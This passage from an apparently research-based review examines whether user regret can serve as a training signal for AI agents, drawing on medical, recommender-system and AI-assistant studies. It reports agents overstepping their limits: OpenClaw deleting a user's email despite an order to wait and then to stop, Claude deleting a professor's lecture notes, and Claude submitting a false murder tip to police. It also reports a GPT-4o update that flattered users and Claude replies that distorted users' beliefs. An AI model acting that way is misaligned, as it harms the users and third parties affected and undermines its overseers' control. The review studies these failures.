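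Gong and colleagues haven't tested the model at another hospital, and they warn that it would overstate the risk wherever regret is less common. A more basic problem for an agent is that none of the five inputs describes the decision. The model can identify an anxious relative who distrusts doctors, but it would predict the same risk of regret whether that person had chosen surgery or refused it. Such predictions are useful to a hospital deciding whom to offer counselling, but an agent choosing between two tickets for a user would get the same prediction for both. The model also predicts the regret of the relative who decided, not of the patient, whereas an agent needs to predict the regret of the person it acts for.

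In *Predicting Chemotherapy Decisional Regret in Older Adults Using Machine Learning*, a student project at the University of Rochester, Aktaş, Bhagat and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for predicting a yes-or-no regret label in 718 cancer patients aged 75 or over. This high score doesn't necessarily mean their model is better than those with lower scores. When they tried to predict the regret score itself, they could explain very little of the variation. Their data included side effects of treatment, which nobody knows in advance, and they didn't test the model on patients from elsewhere.

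*Enhanced Surgical Decision-Making Tools in Breast Cancer* reports models of well-being after breast reconstruction that were trained on patients from ten sites and tested at an eleventh. The AUC for predicting who would be worse off after two years ranged from 0.64 for psychosocial well-being to 0.77 for sexual well-being. Because the models were tested at a new site, these figures are probably a more realistic guide to how well a regret predictor would work with unfamiliar users. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Reconstruction* describes related work by Pfob and colleagues, who predicted satisfaction with the breasts two years after surgery with an AUC of 0.87. They found that different factors drove short-term and long-term satisfaction. This is some of the best evidence in medicine that a model trained on early ratings could learn the wrong predictors of long-term outcomes, although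 it concerns satisfaction, not regret.

### The option not taken

Hillis and colleagues couldn't measure regret among women who were refused sterilisation, because every woman they followed had had the operation. We therefore can't tell from their study whether refusing a woman makes regret less likely. Suppose a doctor refuses to sterilise a 28-year-old because 20% of women her age come to regret the operation. If 30% of the women who were refused came to regret staying fertile, perhaps after an unwanted pregnancy, the operation would lead to less regret than refusal.

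The same project studied one alternative, vasectomy. Among 525 women whose husbands had the operation, 6.1% regretted it within five years, compared with 7% of the women who were sterilised themselves. That comparison may help a couple decide which of them should be sterilised, but not whether either should. Couples also chose for themselves, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Prostate cancer studies have the same problem. Men report more regret after surgery than after radiation, but the men who choose surgery differ from those who choose radiation.

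A model trained on such data can lead an agent to refuse users because they belong to a group with a high regret rate. The sterilisation project recorded more regret among younger, unmarried and non-white women. An agent that declined to act whenever predicted regret was high would refuse these users more often, without evidence that refusal left them better off, and would never collect the labels that could show the refusals were mistaken.

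### Letting a coin decide

Comparing regret on both sides of a decision requires assigning people to each side at random. For *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people could toss a virtual coin to help them with a decision they were struggling with, such as whether to quit their job, leave their partner, go back to school or dye their hair. Heads generally meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. The site recorded about 22,500 usable tosses in a year, and Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

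Many people ignored the coin, so on important decisions those who got heads were only 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. Because the coin was random, the two groups were alike on average before the toss, and any later difference should come from the changes it caused. Levitt's estimates imply that after six months the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by swaying decisions, all of that gain belongs to the 11% it swayed, who gained an average of about 2.2 points (0.24 divided by 0.112). The margin of error runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. At two months their estimated gain was 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

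Levitt also asked whether people had made the correct decision and whether they would decide the same way with perfect foresight, two questions that closely resemble statements on the Decision Regret Scale. On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct), making an important change because of the coin raised the first answer by 0.46 after two months, and the second by 0.29. So people who made a change because of the coin regretted their decision less than people who held off because of it, a comparison that the sterilisation study lacks.

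These early verdicts were barely correlated with later happiness. Across all the decisions, the correlation between calling the decision correct at two months and being happy at six months was 0.10, and for the foresight question it was 0.03. A low correlation is to be expected, since many of the decisions were minor and happiness depends on much else. Still, developers can't assume that regret labels are a good proxy for a user's long-term welfare.

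Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. People who are truly torn should do about equally well either way, on average, but those who made the change did better. On Levitt's evidence, an agent trained to treat inaction as the safe default would, on average, serve torn users badly, such as someone who has hesitated for months over a resignation letter and asks whether to send it. The finding doesn't extend to people who aren't torn, because the coin could only sway those who were close to undecided.

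The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited them largely through the audience of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics book he co-wrote, and its follow-up podcast. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin toss settle their dilemmas. Levitt suggests that some may have wanted to give up control to avoid regret, a motive that could also draw people to AI agents.

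Attrition is a more serious worry. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. Some participants had named friends or relatives beforehand, and the answers these people gave let Levitt check who had dropped out. On important decisions, participants who had followed the coin were more likely to reply at six months than those who hadn't (75% against 68%). Levitt estimates that this difference produced 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence. The estimated gain in happiness would be badly wrong if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found no sign of this, but with only about 100 to 150 people in each group, the check could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The whole result is a gap of a quarter of a point, so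 a modest bias in who replied could produce a good part of it.

Most of the changes in the study were also easier to reverse than sterilisation. People who quit a job can look for another, and some couples get back together. The closest choice to an irreversible one on the website was having a child, with 415 coin tosses. The estimated effect on happiness at six months was −0.45 points, with a margin of error from about −3 to +2, and few of the participants who decided to try for a baby could have had one by then. The evidence for excess caution is therefore weakest for irreversible actions, where an agent's caution matters most.

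## Field studies of regret in social media and recommender systems

A patient in a follow-up study usually gives one regret label for one large decision. Social media users decide many times a day whether to open an app and whether to keep watching, and researchers can ask about those decisions within hours. Platforms choose what these users see with *recommender systems*, which they have mostly tuned to raise *engagement*, meaning clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour. These systems are the largest trial so far of training on what people do instead of what they later think of it.

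### How engagement can rise while users benefit less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a platform that cares only about its users can misjudge what they want from what they consume. They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten the same amount of salad, refilling the bowl would probably have been right.

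Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and treats the preferences of the forward-looking side as the user's real ones. The user watches items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄, the average value of an item while the user is still interested
- W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing
- q, the chance after each item that they are still interested
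- p, the chance that an item makes them go on to the next one on impulse.

On average, the user stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. They then watch another p/(1 − p) on impulse, which bring them nothing and still cost W each. The average session length T and net benefit S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table uses v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1 and gives rounded results.

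| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length will count the two 14-item feeds as equal improvements, although one has raised the user's benefit and the other has nearly eliminated it. If the platform then makes the feed slightly harder to stop than in the last row, the user quits altogether. The platform gets no warning, because sessions get longer at every step up to that point.

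An item's pull can sometimes benefit the user. If more compelling items are also more valuable, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, then as p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11 and the benefit rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that the benefit falls, reaching zero when sessions are almost 19 items long. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until sessions reach 11 items, and session lengths alone don't show where that point is.

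The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that users foresee how much of a visit they will waste, which seems optimistic because people vary in how well they predict their own regret. Users who underestimate the waste would keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off, so the platform might never see them quit.

An experiment on Twitter suggests that what people engage with differs from what they prefer. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and people did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown them less from people they disagreed with. Neither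 the engagement ranking nor the stated-preference ranking used judgements that people made after time to reflect.

### Which sessions people regret

Researchers often study phone use through *experience sampling*, sending people short questions during their ordinary day. In *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018) combined this method with interviews and logs of 86,402 app sessions. People found their phone use less meaningful when they had picked up the phone out of habit to pass the time, and when they used it for entertainment or passive browsing. In interviews they described a loss of autonomy, which fit their survey answers: their sense of having a specific purpose faded as they kept using an app. But participants also said that a meaningless session could be worthwhile as a "micro escape" from a bad situation, so a low rating for meaning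 doesn't necessarily indicate regret.

In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) asked directly about regret and studied individual features of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. They looked at features because one app may contain both messages from friends and an endless supply of videos. Recommendations placed beside a feature that people use on purpose tended to sidetrack them, as when Instagram shows suggested posts next to its search function. Short recommended videos led people to watch "just a bit more" until they had stayed much longer, which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues represent with p.

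In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues studied 17 Android users for a week, using an app that took a screenshot every five seconds during a sample of phone sessions. Participants gave their reason for opening each app. At 8 p.m. each day, they reviewed that day's screenshots and rated each session from 1 to 7 on the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o to sort 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity. In a test sample, its labels matched those of human coders 79% of the time.

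Participants regretted sessions most when they had opened the app for no particular reason, and next most when they had opened it to browse social media. Within the apps, recommended posts and comment threads brought the most regret, and messaging and searching brought the least. Instagram sessions tended to start with messages and posts from accounts the person followed, then shift towards recommended posts after about a minute. In a model that included the person's intention, the time spent and the mix of activities, all three helped to predict regret, and the choice of app no longer made a clear difference.

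These are correlations, and a bored or tired person might both watch more recommended videos and regret more of what they do. Still, people often regretted the content that kept them watching, which is a problem for a system that learns from viewing alone.

People who opened an app to communicate also did something else in about two thirds of sessions. Regret averaged 2.87 when people only communicated, 3.02 when they drifted to something else, and 3.95 when they had meant to browse from the start. On these figures, regret depended much more on what people set out to do than on whether they kept to it. The measure of drifting is crude, though, because a single screenshot of anything else, even an advert, counted.

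### The gap between intended and actual use

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about straying from a plan. For seven days, 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates, wore an $80 smartwatch and let an app log their phone use. When they closed a social media app, a notification prompted them to rate their regret from 1 to 7. They also rated how much time they had spent compared with what they had intended, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). The researchers collected 1,445 usable sessions.

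Sessions were short, with a median of 1.4 minutes, and regret was mild, averaging 3.46. Stable differences between people explained about a fifth of the variation in regret. The rest was variation between sessions by the same person, some of which must be noise in the ratings. This is encouraging for predicting regret about particular actions, because if regret were mostly a matter of temperament, a predictor could do little more than identify the users who tend to feel it.

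The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. When one model included both, the coefficient for the gap dropped only to 0.72, while the one for length fell to 0.18. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people mind losing control of their time more than spending it. Several of the 16 people they interviewed said much the same. One had opened her phone to relax before sleeping and found that two hours had passed.

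This comparison favours the gap, because participants rated it after the session, in the same short survey as their regret. Regretting a session may lead someone to decide that they stayed too long. The phone measured the session's length, so regret couldn't affect it. Part of the gap's advantage may therefore come from asking nearly the same question twice. Guo and colleagues recorded intentions beforehand, and in their data drifting added only 0.15 points of regret, while duration still mattered. Ahmed and colleagues cite that study as showing that regret is highest when behaviour departs from the original goal, but the study's averages don't show that. A fairer test would ask people, before they open the app, how long they mean to stay.

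Regret may also depend on what a session displaces. It was 0.30 points higher between midnight and 10 a.m. than during the rest of the day, after adjusting for night sessions being longer. It was also 0.18 points higher when people came straight from an app used for work, but the margin of error on that estimate includes zero. In the interviews, people most often blamed their regret on having started a session to put off a task, knowing at the time that they were avoiding it. They regretted these sessions from the start, regardless of how they turned out.

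### Predicting regret before a session starts

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to predict which sessions people would regret, using only data available before the person opened the app. Regret ratings varied widely between people, so they counted a session as regretted if its rating was above that person's own median. This counted 495 of the 1,445 sessions as regretted, including many that the person had hardly minded. The inputs were phone data, such as the time of day, recent screen time and how often the person had been switching apps, and watch data on heart rate, skin temperature and movement.

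The results are AUC scores, as in the medical prediction studies, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores below come from testing the model on 30% of each person's sessions after training it on the other 70%, and from testing it on people who were not in the training data.

| Inputs | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Watch only | .701 | .565 |
| Phone only | .732 | .536 |
| Phone and watch | .740 | .555 |

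The model is barely better than guessing for new users. For known users, adding watch data contributes almost nothing on average. Ahmed and colleagues set 0.70 as the minimum score for predictions to be usable for a given person, and only 5 of the 19 people with watch data reached it. Five of the 19 also reached it with phone data alone, but adding the watch raised one person above the threshold, from 0.677 to 0.791, and dropped another below it, from 0.760 to 0.695.

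Even the scores for known users are probably too high. Ahmed and colleagues report 0.740 as an average that counts each person equally, but their results for individuals rule that out. Even if everyone whose score they don't list had scored just under 0.70, the average would be only about 0.73. The figure may instead pool everyone's sessions, which would give more weight to heavy users, one of whom supplied 17% of the data.

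A bigger problem is that they split each person's sessions at random, so sessions from the same day could end up in both the training and test sets. Three of the four inputs in the combined model were the day of the week, the previous day's screen time and the previous day's step count, which are constant within a day. Over a single week, they almost identify the day. If someone was in a bad mood on Tuesday and regretted everything, the model could learn that from some of Tuesday's sessions and apply it to the others. A working system would have to use earlier days to predict regret on later ones, which the experiment didn't test.

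Like the model of relatives' regret in intensive care, this predictor has no inputs that describe the action. It might warn someone against opening Instagram on a bad day, but it can't predict whether they would regret a friend's messages less than a stream of recommended videos. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that much of what shapes regret happens during the session, too late to inform this kind of prediction.

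### Surveys, reports and feedback buttons

Platforms have more data than any of these researchers, and some have begun to train on what users tell them. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe such a system at TikTok, the short-video platform. It places two kinds of survey in the feed. One asks whether the user liked the videos they have just watched. The other asks whether a video was suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A model learns to predict the answers from features of the user and the video, and the platform adds its weighted predictions to the score that decides which videos to show:

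final score = Σ wᵢ p(survey answer i) + other scores.

The other scores include the predicted chances that the user will like the video or follow its creator. The surveys therefore adjust the older system without replacing it.

Few users answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Yu and colleagues trained another model to predict each user's chance of responding, and weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability, so an answer from someone with a 10% chance of responding counts as ten. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, this raised the AUC for predicting answers to the satisfaction survey from .71 to .855. The correction works only if people who respond have the same views as similar people who don't, so it can't account for users who skip the survey because of how they feel about the video. It also can't detect random answers, a problem Yu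 and colleagues leave for later work.

After TikTok launched the system, reports of videos fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. These improvements are small, but the falls in reports and dislikes are reassuring because those measures are separate from the survey answers the model trained on. Some of the same engineers presented another paper on unified survey modelling at RecSys 2025, the main conference on recommender systems.

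In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a paper on YouTube Shorts, Google engineers Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) treat viewing time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as imperfect measurements of a video's value to the viewer, which nobody observes directly. Their model first predicts as much of the behaviour as it can from the length of the video, the viewer's habits and the session. It then explains the rest with three hidden quantities: how much the person consumed, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. The ranking leaves out the measure of how actively people responded, because angry viewers respond actively too.

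In a 14-day trial, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure, so we can't easily tell how close it comes to a considered judgement. The model also still counts consumption in a video's favour. If someone keeps watching on impulse, the model has to detect this from their other responses, and most people give hardly any.

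In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied "tolerance", their term for carrying on with something after realising you don't want it. Recommender systems usually record it as interest. In two surveys, with 6,644 and 3,864 respondents, people described it as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. The researchers then changed a video platform with millions of users so that it no longer treated signs of tolerance as full interest, and the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Platforms may therefore have a commercial reason to reduce regretted viewing. But returning, like watching, may not reflect what people want, and Zou and colleagues note that people return out of habit or for lack of alternatives.

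Complaints are the most direct evidence that someone didn't want a video, but they are scarce. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, examined a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Only about 29% of users pressed "Report" or "Do not recommend" during the month, and more than 95% of those users did so for fewer than one video in a hundred. They watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they complained about it, so viewing time would not have identified the unwanted videos. Kuaishou showed about 8% of these users a video again after they had complained about it.

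Outside auditors have found similar failures at YouTube. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report videos they regretted watching. In its 2021 report, 71% of those videos had come from YouTube's recommendations. The volunteers were self-selected and decided for themselves what counted as a regret, so the figure describes their complaints, not YouTube viewing in general. De Toni and colleagues point out that the public version of the data has no user profiles, which limits its use for studying individuals.

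In 2022 Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 22,000 volunteers, comparing how many unwanted recommendations people received with and without using the buttons. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%. Users have good reason to stop pressing a button that changes little, and if they stop, the platform loses their trust and the regret labels they would have provided.

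De Toni and colleagues propose giving users a firmer limit. The user sets the largest share of unwanted videos they will accept, α. The system raises the score a video needs before it can appear, until

n/(n + 1) × (average share of unwanted videos in past data) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past examples. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for having limited data. Even if no past example contains an unwanted video, the system needs at least 99 of them to promise a limit of 1%. It fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not complained about. The promise applies only on average, and only to videos that users would actually flag.

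### From feeds to agents

None of these platforms trained on judgements made well after the event. TikTok asks about videos that people have just seen, which measures immediate satisfaction. Its results show that a company can train on survey answers at a very large scale, but not that delayed regret is a better target than an immediate rating.

A platform also has far more examples of regret to learn from than the developer of a careful agent would. Ahmed and colleagues collected 495 regretted sessions from 21 people in a week. If an agent makes a seriously regretted mistake once in 1,000 actions, its developer would need about 495,000 labelled actions to collect 495 such mistakes, and each would have done someone more harm than a few wasted minutes.

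Rarity also makes a predictor's warnings less useful. Suppose a model catches 80% of regretted cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If 34% of cases are regretted, as in that study, about two thirds of its warnings are right. If one case in 1,000 is regretted, only about one warning in 250 is right. Users who had to confirm every flagged action would soon stop reading the requests. An agent therefore needs a much more accurate predictor than a feed does, or must limit its warnings to actions that are hard to undo.

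Average regret is a sensible thing for a video platform to reduce, but it is a poor target for an agent because a rare, severe loss barely changes the average. If 999 of 1,000 tasks leave the user with a regret of 1 out of 7, and one wipes their archive and leaves a regret of 7, preventing that loss would lower the average by 0.006 points. If the ordinary tasks had slightly higher regret to begin with, making each of them 0.01 points less annoying would lower the average by more. A limit like the one De Toni and colleagues propose has the same weakness unless it takes account of severity, since a rate of one in a hundred is tolerable for unwanted videos but not for unwanted deletions.

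People also regret scrolling because they failed to stop themselves, a reason that applies only partly to agents. The nearest equivalent is an impulsive request, such as telling an agent at 2 a.m. to buy something expensive. More often, the user would regret what the agent did while they weren't watching.

Comparing intention with action should be easier for an agent, because it usually has the user's request in writing before it acts. A developer could check the action against that request without relying on the user's memory. This would catch an agent that booked the wrong date, but it wouldn't help a traveller who asked for the cheapest flight, got it, and later had to cancel.

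## Regret among users of AI assistants and agents

People often ask AI assistants to write messages to partners, relatives and employers. When a message goes badly, some return to the conversation to complain, which leaves a record of their regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such records in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and compared them with users' ratings.

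### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using language models to read them to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model judged whether each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. An assistant might distort beliefs by confirming that the user is under surveillance, values by declaring a partner "toxic", and actions by scripting every message of a courtship. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

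Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message drafted by Claude to a romantic interest, relative or former partner. Many regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users had adopted a false belief. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it, and some lost money, but most went on believing it and expressed no regret.

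The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
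| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Users evidently don't give lower ratings to conversations that could mislead them, so training on these ratings wouldn't teach a model to avoid such conversations and might teach it to produce more. The comparison is limited because users chose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody rated the more careful reply that Claude could have given. People discussing their relationships might also rate more generously than people fixing code, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain.

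The low ratings for regretted actions partly result from the method. The model identified these cases largely by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they instantly regretted sending a message is unlikely to press thumbs up. But these users had already sent the message and seen what happened, so if they rated the conversation after coming back to it, their rating was closer to a hindsight rating than to a measure of immediate satisfaction.

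False beliefs are a harder problem for regret as a training target, because users can't regret a mistake they haven't noticed. A predictor trained on expressed regret, or on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, would learn that confirming a user's persecution fantasy is safe. Detected cases of false belief were more than twice as common as detected cases of regretted action, but the two leave different evidence in a conversation, so this ratio may not match how often they happen.

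Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation, which is the study's most important limit. Someone who sends a message on Monday and regrets it on Friday may tell a friend, start a new conversation or tell nobody. The rates are therefore lower bounds, possibly far below the true figures, and a user who expressed no regret in a conversation may still have regretted the result. The classifier was also imperfect. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

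Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out distorting replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The share of distorting replies among those picked changed little as the number of replies to choose from grew. This suggests that the reward model didn't favour distorting replies the way users seemed to, but that training on it wouldn't have removed them either.

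### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the earlier version three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal to the model's training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

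Immediate approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

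OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the thumbs ratings may have been only part of the cause. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Immediate reactions still had some value, since user feedback after the full release helped reveal the problem within two days.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring its training closer to users' later judgements, but a user can be satisfied with ChatGPT for months and still regret a particular action, such as sending a resignation letter it encouraged.

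### When the agent presses send

In the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, 20 students tried OpenClaw, an agent that sent messages for them, whereas a chatbot's user has to send them. After each of five tasks, the students rated how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it, and how strongly they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Task | Stakes, according to the researchers | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
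|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out on both trust and approval, although the submission check had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and reached another person. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways too. In particular, the agent only identified the right file for the assignment, so the student could check it before submitting. A fairer test would have the agent send some emails that it could recall and others that it couldn't.

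The evidence that students wanted to approve the email is strong, because they rated that wish directly and their ratings were significantly higher than for every other task. The evidence that they felt regret is weaker. Pochampally and colleagues inferred it from comments, and they had asked each student to name the most confusing or risky part of the task, which invites criticism. The students were told to have the agent write and send the email, so it arguably had permission, but they didn't get to see the email first. They all did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which doesn't show emails before sending them.

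The students also answered within minutes and knew the email had gone to a test account, so they were objecting to how the agent acted, not to the outcome. If a real professor had sent a helpful reply, a student asked a month later might have reported no regret. A model trained on such late answers could learn that sending without a preview is fine, although the students objected to it even when they thought the email was good.

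A fixed rule that the agent must show every email before sending it would have satisfied nearly all the students, so a developer wouldn't need a regret predictor to fix this. The students disagreed much more about the other four tasks. For example, eight of the 20 said they were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. A predictor is more useful where users differ like this, though the stakes are often low.

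### Deleted files and unauthorised actions

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, without her approval. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction while condensing all the mail to fit its working memory. She told it from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting, so she had to run to her computer.

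In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got the files back only because Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't reach. Another case is less certain because it rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relays the author's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 project files in 103 seconds. Cross adds that the agent had instructions to change only a test copy.

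Baude's case also shows how much a regret label can depend on luck. A month later, Baude might report only mild regret because Dropbox had kept the files, but without it the same deletion would have been a disaster. Training on such labels would penalise the same behaviour more heavily when the user has no backup. That makes sense if the agent can see in advance who has one, but otherwise the difference only adds noise to the training signal.

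We can't estimate from news stories how often agents take irreversible or unauthorised actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but one task can involve many actions. If irreversible actions were scattered at random, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the share of 100-action tasks that include one should be lower. Nearly half the sampled calls came from software work, and Anthropic couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. The 0.8% also includes actions that users wanted.

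Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 73% of the tool calls, although this is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it can't undo actions already completed, such as sending an email.

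In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. From 44 documented cases they built 286 simulated tasks, each with an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. They tested four recent models in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort, and found unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, program and effort. More reasoning made no overall difference, and the agents that completed the most tasks were no better at staying within their instructions.

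When agents asked the simulated user something before finishing, they exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the program and the type of task. But the agents decided when to ask, so the result doesn't prove that asking prevents unauthorised actions.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a nearly identical rate for coding agents, which took unauthorised actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks. The researchers built their tasks around situations that encourage agents to do too much, so these figures don't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks.

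Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 tests of four coding products. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, between 0.2% and 4.5%. Claude Code never exceeded its instructions when the request spelled out what the user consented to, but did so in 17.1% of otherwise identical tests without that passage. Developers can therefore prevent much of this behaviour with confirmation steps and explicit limits. A model trained on predicted regret would have to improve on these simpler measures to be worthwhile.

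Users don't always regret unauthorised actions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 36.6% of the runs with unauthorised actions came from tasks where those actions did no direct harm. In one of their examples, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent immediately deletes a few promotional ones. The user has lost nothing of value and may well report no regret, so regret labels wouldn't teach the agent to stay within what the user has authorised. Users can also regret actions they fully authorised, as with the traveller who had to cancel the cheapest flight.

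Sometimes an agent harms people whom nobody would ask for a regret label. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Claude submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide.

### Regret, blame and self-blame

Yue called the email deletion a "rookie mistake", which suggests that she blamed herself for trusting the agent with a real inbox. Some users who regretted messages drafted by Claude also blamed themselves, for ignoring their intuition, while others told Claude that it had made them do stupid things.

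*Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) tested whether the source of bad advice changes these reactions. Participants imagined going to a shop to buy one phone, taking advice to buy another at the same price, and later realising that the first would have suited them better. The advice came from either a shop clerk or a website running an algorithm. Participants reported their feelings about the purchase, then imagined that a year had passed and reported them again.

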